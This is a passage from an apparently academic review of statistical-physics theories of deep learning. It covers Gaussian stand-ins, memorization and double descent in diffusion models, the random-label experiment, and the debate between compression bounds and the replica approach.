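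Gaussian stand-ins fail when the classes differ in ways that their means and covariances do not capture. Suppose one input is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the first class and a standard Gaussian variable in the second. It has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, so the stand-ins are identical. The theory therefore predicts chance accuracy, although a network could learn to tell the classes apart perfectly.

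Image classifiers do learn differences in higher-order statistics, but not at the start of training. In 2023 Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt trained networks either on CIFAR-10 or on Gaussian approximations of each of its classes, and tested both on real photographs. Early in training the two did equally well. Later the networks trained on photographs did better, because they had begun to use higher-order statistics. The Gaussian theory is therefore most reliable for fixed features and early training, and least reliable for the features that give deep networks their advantage.

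### Memorization in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network sees mixtures

y = √(1−Δ) x + √Δ ξ

of an image x and Gaussian noise ξ, and learns to estimate the noise. Its task is a regression, so one might expect very large networks to generalize well even after fitting their training data, as they do in image classification.

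However, a perfect fit to a finite set of images leads to memorization. The best estimate of the clean image is then Σ a_μ x^μ, an average over the training images with weights

a_μ ∝ exp(−|y − √(1−Δ) x^μ|²/2Δ).

If all images have the same length, this is the softmax step of a dense associative memory that stores the training set. Removing the noise step by step then retrieves one of the stored images.

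In 2024 Giulio Biroli and colleagues used the random energy model to calculate when a single image dominates the sum of the exponentials. For images with d independent Gaussian pixels, the image present in y contributes about e^(−d/2) to the sum, and the other n images together contribute about nΔ^(d/2) e^(−d/2). The image present in y therefore dominates once Δ falls below n^(−2/d). For 2,048 images of 32 × 32 pixels, this happens when noise still makes up 98.5% of the variance. Delaying it until noise makes up half the variance would require 2⁵¹² images. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated, which lowers the effective d, but the number of images needed still grows exponentially with the effective d.

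Diffusion models can therefore produce new images only because training does not reach the perfect fit. In 2025 Bao Pham and colleagues studied the transition from memorization to generalization as the training set grows. They found that during this transition a model repeatedly generated certain images that were not in the training set. These images correspond to the mixture states of a Hopfield network.

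To study the effect of network size, Urfin and colleagues trained networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on up to 8,192 photographs of faces, each with m fixed samples of noise. The test loss had a double-descent peak roughly where the number of parameters equalled nmd, the total number of noise values to predict (17 million for 2,048 images and m = 8). Beyond the peak, the loss settled above its earlier minimum because the network approached the estimate that memorizes the training set. A solvable model with random features and Gaussian data behaves in the same way, though the height of the peak depends on the number of images only in the real networks.

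In normal training, each image appears with about 2,000 different noise samples. For CIFAR-10, the same count would then put the peak near 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the count to hold in general, but it may explain why practitioners see only the rise in the loss before the peak.

Early stopping solves much of the problem. Bonnaire and others had found that the training time needed to generate good images does not depend on n, while the time until a network memorizes the training images grows in proportion to n. A larger training set therefore leaves more time to stop in between. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each network at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and larger networks always had lower test loss. A separate measure of image quality still had a peak. The experiments used one data set and networks much smaller than the leading image generators.

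### The random-label experiment

In several of these comparisons, the solved models predict the form of a result but not its numerical values. Critics of the approach explain this by pointing out that real data have structure that random inputs lack, that a trained network is not a sample from an equilibrium distribution, and that in practice the student is not given its teacher's architecture.

The best-known evidence that structure matters comes from a 2017 experiment originally aimed at a different theory. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with all labels replaced by random ones. The networks still fitted every training example, although nothing they learned could help with new images. With the true labels, the same networks generalized well. Bounds based on a network's ability to fit random labels, such as those from Rademacher complexity, therefore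 cannot explain the difference, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney replied in the same year that researchers in statistical mechanics had already done much of this rethinking. The perceptron, too, can fit random labels and still learn from a teacher. Martin and Mahoney used two numbers to describe a deep network, an effective load and an effective temperature. Wrong labels reduce the effective load, as they do for a Hebb student, and stopping training early raises the effective temperature. With enough wrong labels, a network trained to the end crosses into a phase where it fits the data without generalizing. This account is qualitative and gives neither a way to calculate the two numbers for a given network nor the location of the phase boundary.

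Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, defends older learning theory instead. A Gaussian process, which is not a deep network, also fits noisy labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson explains such results with bounds that depend on the solution a network finds rather than on all the solutions it could represent. If a trained network compresses to C bits, then with 95% probability its error exceeds its training error by at most

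√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + 3)/2n].

For 50,000 images and a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound is 26%. A network that has fitted 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits, so the bound exceeds 100%. The bound therefore separates Zhang's two cases without assuming anything about the distribution of the images. But unlike the solved models, it gives only an upper limit on the error, not its value.

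### Where the dispute stands

Wilson holds that generalization never needed rethinking. Jeffares and van der Schaar see little evidence that double descent and similar puzzles affect real applications, and think these puzzles are worth studying mainly as tests of broader theories.

Some statistical physicists share these doubts. Gabrié and colleagues write that replica calculations apparently fall short of describing general deep networks. Successful algorithms seem more likely to find solutions that generalize well, and a calculation for typical solutions may miss these, as in the binary perceptron. They consider how these algorithms behave away from equilibrium an open problem. Work on mismatched architectures is also incomplete. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) derives a bound for deep networks that cannot represent the source of their data exactly, but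 no precise formula for their error.

The strongest recent case for the physicists' approach is *Statistical physics of deep learning*, which solves networks with wide, trainable layers. Its theory keeps the number of examples per weight fixed. The paper argues that large language models work in a similar regime, because they use computing power most efficiently when parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion. However, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the few examples per weight at which the theory's transitions occur. The paper states only the hope that the theory will be qualitatively relevant to such models.
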